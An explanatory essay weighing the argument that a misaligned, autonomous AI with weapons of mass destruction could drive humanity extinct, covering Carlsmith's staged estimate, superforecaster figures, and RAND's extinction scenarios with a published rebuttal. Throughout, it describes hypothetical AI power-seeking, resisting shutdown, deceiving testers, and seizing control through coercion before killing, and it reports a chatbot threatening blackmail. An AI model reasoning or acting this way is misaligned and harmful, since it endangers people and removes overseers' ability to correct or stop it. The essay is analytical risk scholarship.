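# Misaligned AI, autonomous action and weapons of mass destruction: the combined argument for extinction risk

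## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

One much-discussed argument holds that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction if a single system had aims that conflict with human interests, could act on them without people, and could gain access to weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons). This worry has spread from specialist writing to ordinary news. In September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publicly warned that AI might kill off humanity, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* described two broad paths to catastrophe for general readers, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it.

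The philosophy paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction. It separates accidents and misuse, where weapons of mass destruction are the particular concern, from AI systems that pursue goals at odds with human values. The combined argument takes the weapons from the first category and the actor from the second, so the AI itself uses the weapons rather than a terrorist or a state. The evidence is awkward to handle because a finding can bear on one part of the argument and not the other. If a chatbot would help a malicious person with a weapon, that is evidence about access to weapons but not about the chatbot's own aims, while a model that deceives its testers raises a question only about aims.

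None of the three conditions has much effect alone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes an early version of a leading chatbot that occasionally produced threats, including one to blackmail and ruin a user. Nobody intended such outputs, but a chatbot with no means to carry out a threat can only make it. An AI system that ran a port for months without anyone approving its steps would have plenty of autonomy, but if its aims matched those of the port's operators, it would have no reason to attack anyone. A third system might know enough science to help with a weapon but only answer questions. Its answers would have no effect outside the conversation unless somebody acted on them, which would be human misuse.

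Bengio and colleagues divide the problem similarly. They write that people lose control of AI only if systems have the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity.

### Misalignment, power-seeking, autonomy and weapons access

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, in ways that conflict with human interests. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes it from ordinary failure with the example of a system built to make money on the stock market. If the system loses money because it misjudged a share price, its competence is at fault, not its aims. He suggests that misalignment is more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation.

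Calling an AI misaligned also does not imply that it is malicious or conscious. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned an aim that matched the intended one throughout training but no longer did once the coin moved.

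Most misalignment does not threaten humanity's survival. Carlsmith imagines an AI system in charge of an electrical grid whose faulty objectives lead it to supply only one of two towns during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the fault could threaten humanity as a whole only if the system also sought power, for example by breaking into other computers for extra processing power or resisting its operators when they tried to take it off the grid. Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence because they help with almost any other aim. Philosophers call such intermediate aims instrumental. Self-preservation is the standard example, since a system that has been shut down cannot pursue its other aims. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different agents would share these instrumental aims.

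"Power" can mean several things. Few versions of the argument discuss the notion at length, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). A leading theorem on the subject treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent could seek that ability out of a selfless wish to benefit humanity, so a proof that capable agents tend to keep their options open does not by itself show that they have harmful aims.

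Autonomy is the ability to carry out long plans in the world without people directing or approving the steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, contrast a system that answers a question and stops with one that chooses its own intermediate steps, acts, examines the result and continues. They also distinguish how much freedom an operator grants a system from how reliably the system uses it. An agent may fail to carry out a long plan on its own because it is too weak to use its freedom well or because people supervise it too closely.

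Permissions are what a deployed system is authorised to do with the tools and systems it can reach. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from affordances, which are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system's surroundings offer. For example, a connection to a company's database is an affordance, and the operator can permit the system to read the database but not write to it.

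Weapons access means the knowledge, materials, equipment or control of existing systems that anyone would need to use a weapon of mass destruction. Knowledge is the part a language model could most easily have, but it would still need much more, because being able to describe an action in text doesn't mean being able to perform it. An AI system might get the rest through people. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as possible ways to get human labour. Even a system confined to text can have some influence, because people may rely on what it produces.

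Researchers often measure uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other sources of help. Because uplift measures what people can do with AI assistance, it is only indirect evidence of what an AI could do on its own.

### Mass death, extinction and disempowerment

Writers on AI risk use the words "catastrophic" and "existential" loosely. Swoboda and colleagues find that both critics and proponents of the extinction worry switch between the two. The term p(doom), insiders' shorthand for a personal guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, also has no fixed meaning. Axios reports that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put his figure at 10% to 20%, though he calls such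 numbers wild guesses, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put his at 99.99%. Different definitions may explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

Extinction means the death of every human being. A war or an epidemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be among the worst events in history but would fall far short of extinction. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives but loses its influence over its own future for good, though people might remain numerous and even prosperous. Existential catastrophe includes both, along with any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors could never recover.

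Evidence for one of these outcomes is weak evidence for another, because each faces different obstacles. Anyone who argues that a weapon that kills millions could lead to extinction has to explain why nobody would interrupt the process and why nobody would survive it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations live far apart, depend on infrastructure to varying degrees, and may be able to adapt after their institutions are gone. A convincing demonstration that an AI system could cause a mass-casualty attack would not address these obstacles to extinction.

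Disempowerment may not involve any deaths. Governments and firms could hand over decisions to AI a few at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they had no realistic way of taking them back. Evidence that they were doing so would support the fear of disempowerment but would provide very little evidence about whether anyone would die. It would also have to show that the loss of control was permanent, which a long period of dependence on machines does not show. Carlsmith's argument leads to disempowerment, and he makes it a separate premise that this would be an existential catastrophe.

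Loss of control is the step between the conditions and these outcomes. It means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on whether people could regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the loss to be lasting. Bengio and colleagues use the term only when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this stricter definition but allows that even a permanent loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe.

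### How the conditions combine

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if the outcome must happen once the condition holds. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for an ordinary fire but not sufficient. Stix and colleagues apply this distinction to what they call a state of vulnerability, in which advanced AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control. They regard this state as necessary for a loss of control but not sufficient, because it also takes a catalyst. The catalyst might be misalignment or a simple malfunction, so good aims do not guarantee safety.

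An argument is conjunctive when its conclusion needs all of its premises to be true. The argument from harmful aims, autonomy and weapons access has this form, so removing any one of the three blocks that route to extinction. An argument is disjunctive when its conclusion follows if any one of several routes succeeds. For example, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts every possible killing of all or almost all humans through AI into five categories, all of which humanity has to prevent. Four cover killings intended by states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself, and the fifth covers killings that no one intended.

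Their stories show how much the three-condition argument leaves out. In the unintended case, an economy of machines crowds out farming until most of the remaining people starve, and no weapon of mass destruction appears. In the story about institutions, a robotics company turns to a biological weapon during a conflict with governments, and the harmful aims belong to the company. (Because they count "almost all" humans, their category is also slightly wider than extinction.)

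Many arguments mix the two forms. Weapons access is one condition in a conjunctive argument, but a system might meet it by making a weapon, taking control of an existing one or getting people to act on its behalf, any of which would be enough.

Probability theory turns the conjunctive form into a multiplication. Let A stand for harmful aims, B for autonomy and C for weapons access, all in the same system over the same period. The probability that all three hold is the probability of A, times the probability of B if A holds, times the probability of C if both A and B hold:

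P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the chain rule, in which each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier conditions being met. The third is therefore the probability that an AI system will get hold of such weapons if it already has harmful aims and can carry out long plans without help, not the probability for AI systems in general.

If, for illustration, P(A) is 0.2, P(B given A) is 0.5 and P(C given A and B) is 0.1, the product is 0.01. A forecaster who used 0.02 for the last figure, because that seemed right for AI systems in general, would get 0.002, a fifth of the correct figure. The general figure could also be too high, for example if early signs of harmful aims led governments to guard weapons more closely. The chain rule doesn't require the conditions to be independent, but multiplying the three general figures is safe only if they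 are, and a single fact, such as very high capability, might make several of them more likely at once.

Nor is the product the probability of extinction. Harmful aims, autonomy and weapons access are not sufficient even together, since the system has to use the weapons, defences have to fail, and nobody can survive. If E stands for extinction caused by AI, the route needs one more factor:

P(A and B and C and E) = P(A and B and C) × P(E given A and B and C)

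If that factor is also given an invented probability of 0.1, one in a hundred becomes one in a thousand. The total probability of extinction from AI is this figure plus the probability of extinction from AI with at least one of A, B and C missing. Two people with similar beliefs about the technology can reach quite different numbers if one thinks mainly about adding conditions to a route, which can never raise its probability, and the other thinks mainly about adding routes, which can never lower the total.

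People who agree on the arithmetic disagree about how to use it. Some estimate the probability of each stage and multiply, as Carlsmith does for a related argument with six premises. Others doubt that an AI system could complete the chain, because killing every person is so hard. RAND, a policy research organisation, has examined that difficulty in a study of extinction. A third group argues that the danger does not depend on any single chain, because a capable enough system with harmful aims could succeed by a route that nobody has thought of.

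## Estimating the risk stage by stage

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his six-premise argument in April 2021 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He wanted to estimate how likely AI systems are to seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see it.

One reason to estimate the risk in stages is that someone who has to name a probability of existential catastrophe outright has almost nothing to go on, since no such event has happened. Narrower questions, such as whether companies will have strong reasons to build a certain kind of system, at least relate to things people already know about. A single overall guess can also hide how many separate assumptions it makes. Carlsmith also prefers a rough number to a phrase such as "significant risk" because it makes disagreement more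 productive. In the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he granted that splitting up a claim has its dangers but saw no reason to stop doing it.

### The systems in question

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power when done at a high level. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. He deliberately sets this bar lower than matching people at everything, and accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening. Several smaller programs working together can count as one system.

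Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A person does this when they plan a trip from New York to San Francisco and then take it. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also plans in this sense. A thermostat does not, and a language model that writes out a business plan on request does not either, unless it is choosing its words to promote some objective.

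A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world is accurate enough to predict how power would help it. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. The argument requires strategic awareness as well as planning, because a system that cannot predict how power would help it has no instrumental reason to seek any.

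An APS system may lack autonomy. Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions may still be an agentic planner, so people might have to carry out everything an APS system proposes.

### From six premises to about 5%

Each premise is a claim about what will happen by 2070, and the probabilities are conditional, as the chain rule requires.

**Timelines.** Carlsmith gave a 65% probability that it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems. He relied on forecasts by colleagues and outside experts, and he invited readers with other forecasts to use their own number. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but anything below about 10% struck him as oddly confident.

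Carlsmith gives an 80% probability that there will be strong incentives to build AI systems that plan strategically. He uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table that burns. Similarly, developers might build strategic planners because that is the cheapest way to get useful work done. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the work instead. Carlsmith takes this seriously because people have often wrongly assumed that a machine would need human abilities to do a human task.

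**Alignment difficulty, 40%.** The premise is that it will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. Because this is a comparison, the premise could be false even if alignment is hard. Carlsmith expects perfect alignment to be very difficult. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thinks training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot with that. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment, unless the system deceives its testers.

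**High-impact failures, 65%.** Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The main reason for doubt is that smaller failures would probably come first and give people a chance to respond. But Carlsmith expects the least careful developers to deploy risky systems anyway and other developers to feel pressure to keep up.

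**Disempowerment, 40%.** The fifth premise is that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Six hurricanes' worth of damage is far short of that. But if the previous four premises are true, people have already failed to prevent a disaster they had strong reasons to prevent, and Carlsmith was not sure they would recover in time.

The estimated probability that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe is 95%. The remaining 5% allows for the possibility that the systems in charge would create a good future.

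Multiplying the figures gives the total:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers cannot tell from it which stages he had changed his mind about.

He never claimed much precision. When he put low and high figures into every stage, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also had more general doubts, because the whole story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go" and most of the people he discussed it with already worried about AI.

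Carlsmith also cautions that the product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected that this way of dividing the risk may bias estimates downwards. Another reviewer, the safety researcher Nate Soares, reached a far higher total.

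Carlsmith also wrote a three-premise version to see whether the number of stages was affecting the result. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming possible, 35% to alignment being much harder than building systems that are misaligned but attractive to deploy, and 20% to those systems causing an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. He acknowledged that this is weak confirmation, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

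### The superforecasters' figures

A better check is to give the same premises to other people. The forecasting company Good Judgment gave them to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for the project, and Carlsmith described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made final updates in May 2023. The published figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts.

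| Premise | Report, 2021 | Multiplied so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Multiplied so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure given | about 5% | | 1% | |

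The superforecasters' median estimates for the stages multiply to about 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. This does not show that any of them made a mistake, because a group's median stage estimates need not multiply to its median overall estimate, even when each forecaster's own estimates are consistent.

Suppose three forecasters estimate the probability of two stages. One gives 10% and 80%, another gives 80% and 10%, and the last gives 10% to both. Multiplying each forecaster's figures gives totals of 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%. But the median for each stage is 10%, and multiplying those two medians gives only 1%. The median at each stage can come from a different person, so the product of the medians may reflect a combination of views that no individual holds. Some superforecasters may also have given totals that did not match their own stage figures, but we cannot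 tell from the gap between 0.2% and 1% whether they did.

The comparison is still useful because it shows where the two sides disagree. Through the alignment difficulty stage, the superforecasters' estimates multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. The running totals are close after high-impact failures, then differ by nearly a factor of ten after disempowerment, to which he gave 40% and they gave 5%. The superforecasters took both the technology and the difficulty of alignment seriously, but they thought it much less likely than Carlsmith did that large failures would follow, and less likely still that humanity would fail to recover from them.

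The figures for catastrophe also differ a lot, but Carlsmith regards whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as largely an ethical question, and he saw little reason to defer to forecasters on it. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95%, the product of their medians would have been about 0.5%, and most of the gap between their estimate and his would remain.

Overall figures alone are much less helpful than estimates for each stage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise with 22 participants. A concerned group of experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while a sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. These totals differ by a factor of more than 100, but they don't show whether the groups disagreed about the technology, human institutions,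 or what counts as a catastrophe.

### What the stages can and cannot settle

Knowing where people disagree also shows which evidence should matter to them. Suppose it became certain that developers will be able to build APS systems before 2070 and will have strong incentives to do so. If the later figures stayed the same, Carlsmith's original total would rise from about 5% to about 10%, and the product of the superforecasters' medians would rise from 0.2% to 0.3%. So impressive progress in AI would do little by itself to bring the two sides' estimates together. But the later figures might change too, because very rapid progress would leave people less time to learn from early failures. That would be a reason to raise the probabilities of high-impact failures and disempowerment.

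Evidence about how well people detect and contain misbehaving systems would do more to narrow the differences between estimates, because it bears on the stages where they differ most. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) takes a similar approach in its appendix, which matches the premises to closely related claims. One of these is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can look for this knowledge in existing models, but for the disempowerment stage they have to rely on smaller failures and analogies because they cannot observe humanity permanently losing control.

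Splitting an argument into stages does not make the figure for each stage more reliable. Few people could say with confidence that their probability of disempowerment is 40% rather than 30% or 50%, and differences of that size compound when the stages are multiplied. If Carlsmith had set every one of his figures ten percentage points lower, his total would have been 1.6%. If he had set the first five ten points higher and the last at 99%, it would have been about 12.5%.

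Definitions can have similar effects. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged them. The group also put the chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work) by 2070 at 40%, half the 80% it gave for APS systems by the same date. The answers are compatible because the two thresholds differ, but Carlsmith was unsure whether the difference could justify so large a gap.

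Forecasting records help only a little with this, since they come mostly from questions that were resolved within a few years. Carlsmith gave this as one reason for not moving far towards the superforecasters' estimates. Another was that their written arguments had not persuaded him much. He did move somewhat, reasoning that if higher figures from them would have made him more worried, lower figures should make him less worried. It seems right to treat their numbers as evidence, but not as a measurement of the risk.

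### Weapons as one means to disempowerment

Weapons do not appear in any of the six premises. Carlsmith brings them up when he discusses whether people could correct a system that had begun to seek power. He lists things that might help such a system compete with people, including computing power, money, automated factories, human labour, social influence, new technology and destructive capacity. His examples of destructive capacity include biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, armed drones, mass surveillance and attacks on food or water supplies. A system might use weapons only as a threat, or it might rely mostly on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services until people depended on it.

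Carlsmith gives some reasons why an AI system could have an advantage in a war. It might have no "return address" to retaliate against, which would weaken deterrence, and a biological weapon would not make it ill. But people would have advantages of their own, since they built the world's infrastructure for human use. He also points out that a misaligned system may not be willing to use every means of gaining power. Developers might train away its readiness to hurt people directly while it kept seeking power in other ways.

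The three conditions of the combined argument therefore match the six premises only loosely. Harmful aims correspond roughly to the premises about alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. Autonomy depends partly on what APS systems can do and partly on how people deploy them. Access to weapons is one of many influences on the probability of disempowerment.

So if no human or machine could get hold of weapons of mass destruction, the combined argument would no longer lead to extinction, but Carlsmith's total would fall only somewhat. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the futures in which AI disempowers humanity depend on these weapons. Removing them would lower his 40% for disempowerment to 30%, and the total would fall from 5.1% to 3.9%.

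His disempowerment premise also covers futures in which people survive, so his 5% is not an estimate of extinction. Someone who accepts his figures should put the probability of extinction through AI-controlled weapons before 2070 below 5%, perhaps far below, unless they think such an extinction could easily happen even if one of his premises were false.

### Conditions without a formula

Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, also divide the problem into parts, but they refuse to combine the parts in one universal equation. For a system that acts on its own or nearly so, they consider five properties:

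- **Capability** is what the system can do at the relevant tasks. A narrow ability may be enough if the system works through a powerful interface.
- **Autonomy** means roughly what it does in the combined argument.
- **Access** covers its channels of influence, including software tools and people who act on its output. The same model can be much more dangerous in one setting than in another.
- **Persistence** is how long its activity continues. Memory, scheduled tasks or an institution's dependence on the system can all prolong it, without any desire for self-preservation.
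- **Strategic competence** is the ability to anticipate how people and other systems will respond, and to change plans when they do.

To these they add the weakness of the surrounding safeguards, which include testing, monitoring, containment and governance. For misaligned systems they write the whole relationship as

ρ = f(C, A, X, P, S, M, W)

where ρ is a risk score, C is capability, A autonomy, X access, P persistence and S strategic competence. M is how far the system's behaviour departs from what people intended, and W is the weakness of the safeguards. They deliberately leave the function f unspecified. They do not assume that every factor has to be high, that the factors are independent, or even that more of any one of them always means more danger.

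Their reason is that different routes to catastrophe depend on different things. A system with little autonomy could help a malicious user, and a single action could do great damage without persistence or clever planning. Suppose someone scored each factor from 0 to 1 and multiplied the scores. A system that ran only briefly might get 0.1 for persistence, which would cut its risk score to a tenth of what full persistence would give, even if one brief action was enough to cause a catastrophe.

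This objection does not count against Carlsmith's method. Multiplying degrees of autonomy and persistence does not give a probability, but his premises are events that either happen or do not, so multiplying their conditional probabilities gives the probability that all of them happen. Sienicki and Sienicki use the chain rule themselves, multiplying the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI by the probability that it leads to an existential outcome. They add a separate term for existential outcomes that occur without one, such as a gradual loss of human influence.

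Their approach makes it harder to overlook a route that does not fit a single chain, but the list does not produce an estimate of the risk. Two readers could accept all of it and still give estimates that differ a thousandfold, and the framework would not show which factor they disagree about. The list also has no separate entry for weapons, because control of a weapon would be one form of access among many.

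## The view that the chain is very hard to complete

An AI system with harmful aims, autonomy and a weapon of mass destruction would still have to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined this last step for RAND in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) and concluded that it would be immensely difficult, though they could not show that it was impossible. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI systems would get enough power to try.

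### What RAND tested

Vermeer described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread to be wiped out. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis by working out how an AI system might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone, not just cause civilisation to collapse.

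Vermeer's team asked only whether AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. People can therefore use the results whether they think misalignment almost certain or fanciful. For the same reason, the study gives no probability of extinction. Vermeer says that forecasters often put the risk from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and that his team doubted such figures were much use to policymakers.

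The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easier to defend than it looks. A scenario with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would not refute it, though most people would want to know about that risk. Three scenarios are also a small sample of the possibilities, so finding no counterexample among them is only moderate evidence that none exists.

### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team supposed that an AI system could launch them all, and judged that some people would most likely survive. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. A nuclear winter would also follow, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. But the team calculated that even the worst choice of targets would produce less ash than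 the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The comparison with the meteor is reassuring only if it would take that much ash to kill every human. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review from 2025, notes that some cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped out humans if they had happened now. Researchers also disagree about how bad a nuclear winter would be. A comment on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* contrasts a group at Rutgers University, which is highly concerned about smoke from firestorms, with one at Los Alamos, which finds that such firestorms are very unlikely to form. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* predicts a mass extinction in which most humans would starve. But even this prediction is that most people would die, not all, and RAND's argument depends on that difference.

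A group of experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* gave a more worrying assessment in 2026. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, they examined 17 threats and found that only nuclear war and the malicious use of AI had "extinction potential" this century. They stressed that famine would reach regions far from the fighting. They also counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. These incidents are a good reason to fear a nuclear war, but they don't show whether anyone would survive one. The group's conclusion is compatible with RAND's, because the group considered the likelihood low and Vermeer says only that a nuclear war would "most likely" fall short of extinction.

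Counting survivors soon after a nuclear war may understate the risk of extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes RAND researchers conceding that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. They thought the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to rebuild. So it is reasonable to think that nuclear weapons alone would probably not cause extinction, but not to rule it out.

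### Pathogens

Vermeer's team did consider a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. Diseases spread from person to person, so an attacker would not have to reach everyone directly. But even if everyone on Earth caught a pathogen that killed 99.99% of those infected, more than 800,000 people would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. In practice, some communities would never meet an infected person, so the number of survivors would be higher.

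The researchers believed that someone could probably design pathogens that killed nearly everyone they infected, but that the main obstacle to extinction was that people would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. An AI system trying to cause extinction would then have to find the isolated communities and kill them by some other means. This would be the hardest part of its task, and it would come as the deaths of so many workers were shutting down the power stations and data centres that the system ran on.

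The report is more cautious about this scenario than Vermeer's article. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, the researchers say they could not determine whether it was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that they also pictured people, not an autonomous AI system, overseeing and carrying out a biological attack. That makes the scenario closer to human misuse than to the combined argument.

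### Deliberate heating of the climate

Industry can make greenhouse gases that are much more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team concluded that deliberately producing enough of them could leave no part of the Earth habitable. Unlike a war or an epidemic, this would affect even the most isolated community. The team did not think that AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people could move, if necessary as far as the poles.

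This was the closest they came to refuting their hypothesis. They called it "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification, but added that it was unclear how AI might help cause it. The hypothesis was about AI, so a danger that AI might not contribute to does not refute it. The researchers thought it could not happen by accident, because someone would have to run a vast industrial operation and hide its purpose from international monitors.

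The scenario also fits the combined argument poorly, because greenhouse gases are not weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense, and this route would still exist if governments made all such weapons unreachable. Among the weapons the argument covers, only pathogens seem to offer a plausible way of killing everyone. The study had no separate scenarios for chemical and radiological weapons, but its argument about how widely people are spread applies to them even more strongly. Neither passes from person to person, so an attacker would have to deliver enough of it to every place where people live.

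The researchers considered each method separately in the three scenarios, and admitted that a capable adversary might combine several. For example, a pathogen might not have to be as lethal if a nuclear attack then hit the places where people had survived. But combining methods helps an attacker only if the second reaches people the first missed, and remoteness would make the same people hard to reach by either method.

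### Are RAND's four requirements necessary?

The researchers identified four things that an AI system would need in any of the scenarios: the aim of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it. Vermeer writes that a system lacking any one of them would fail. He also considers it plausible that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

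RAND's list resembles the three conditions of the combined argument but is stricter about aims. A system that seeks only money or computing power can meet the combined argument's condition of misalignment, whereas RAND requires the system to aim at extinction. This requirement is convincing within the three scenarios, because survivors would be scattered and hard to find, and a system that wasn't trying to kill them would have little reason to keep looking. Extinction need not be the system's final goal, since it might try to kill everyone only because people could interfere with another goal.

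Outside those scenarios, extinction can happen without anyone aiming for it. People have wiped out many animal species by clearing their habitat, usually without meaning to. Critch and Tsimerman apply the same reasoning to humans in their story of machines crowding out farming. So the first requirement seems necessary for extinction by weapons, but not for every route to extinction.

An AI system would need some influence over the physical world, but it would not have to control machinery itself if it could get people to do so. The RAND researchers allow for this in their pathogen scenario, where the system could rely on either human help or capable robots. A system that was very good at influencing people would need less control of physical systems, and vice versa. Anyone who estimated a probability for each ability and multiplied them as if they were separate requirements could therefore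 underestimate the risk.

The requirement to operate without human maintainers follows from the need to hunt down survivors after society has collapsed, so it is less convincing where survivors would not need to be hunted down. The Sociable lists the minimum capabilities for the climate scenario as organising large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealing what was going on, and having extinction as an objective. Survival without people is not on that list. Once released, the gases would keep heating the Earth even if the AI system stopped running, so a system that did not value its own survival would not need to meet this requirement. In the pathogen scenario the requirement seems much harder to avoid, although RAND analysts have warned elsewhere that hostile AI might one day take over millions of robots through a software update.

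The main objection to the study starts from the point that secrecy matters while people could still stop the system if they found out, but would matter much less to a system already strong enough to win openly.

### Taking control before killing anyone

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND's researchers considered the wrong sequence of events. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, because the survivors submit once enough people have been killed to show that resistance is pointless.

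Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and led the country to surrender. An AI system might need to kill even fewer people if it could manipulate what people believed or hire them with stolen money. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed. For example, it could order some people to kill others, or have them build weapons on a false pretext. Isolated communities would be less of an obstacle, because the system could take centuries to find them.

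The Dutch example is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. The Germans had already invaded with a large army and fought for days before the bombing, so victory took more than killing 1,150 people. The threat to bomb more cities worked because everyone could see that Germany had the aircraft to do it. An AI system would first have to acquire comparable forces, or convince people that it had them. The Netherlands was also one small country, whereas the argument requires an AI to control all of humanity, including rival governments with nuclear weapons. The occupation also lasted only five years, although foreign armies had to end it, and people living under a worldwide AI regime would have no foreign armies to help them.

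The reply also depends on the system still wanting to kill people after it had taken control. For many misaligned systems, the main reason to harm people would be to stop them from interfering, and this reason becomes much weaker once people cannot interfere. Other reasons might remain, such as wanting the land and energy that people use. So the control-first route makes killing everyone easier but may remove much of the motive for it. Someone who estimates the risk this way needs a separate probability that a system in full control would choose to kill everyone, and the Rotterdam example provides no evidence about that.

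One reader commented that the Observatory had moved the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone, and losing control would not make nuclear weapons any better at that. The author replied that whoever controls a population can do whatever they like with it. This does not refute any of RAND's three findings, because the warheads, pathogens and gases would be no more deadly than before. But it weakens RAND's general conclusion that extinction would be very hard for AI to cause. That conclusion relies on people hiding, resisting and noticing what is going on, and a system that already ruled them could prevent much of that. The reply therefore shifts the question to whether an AI system could take control of humanity at all, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

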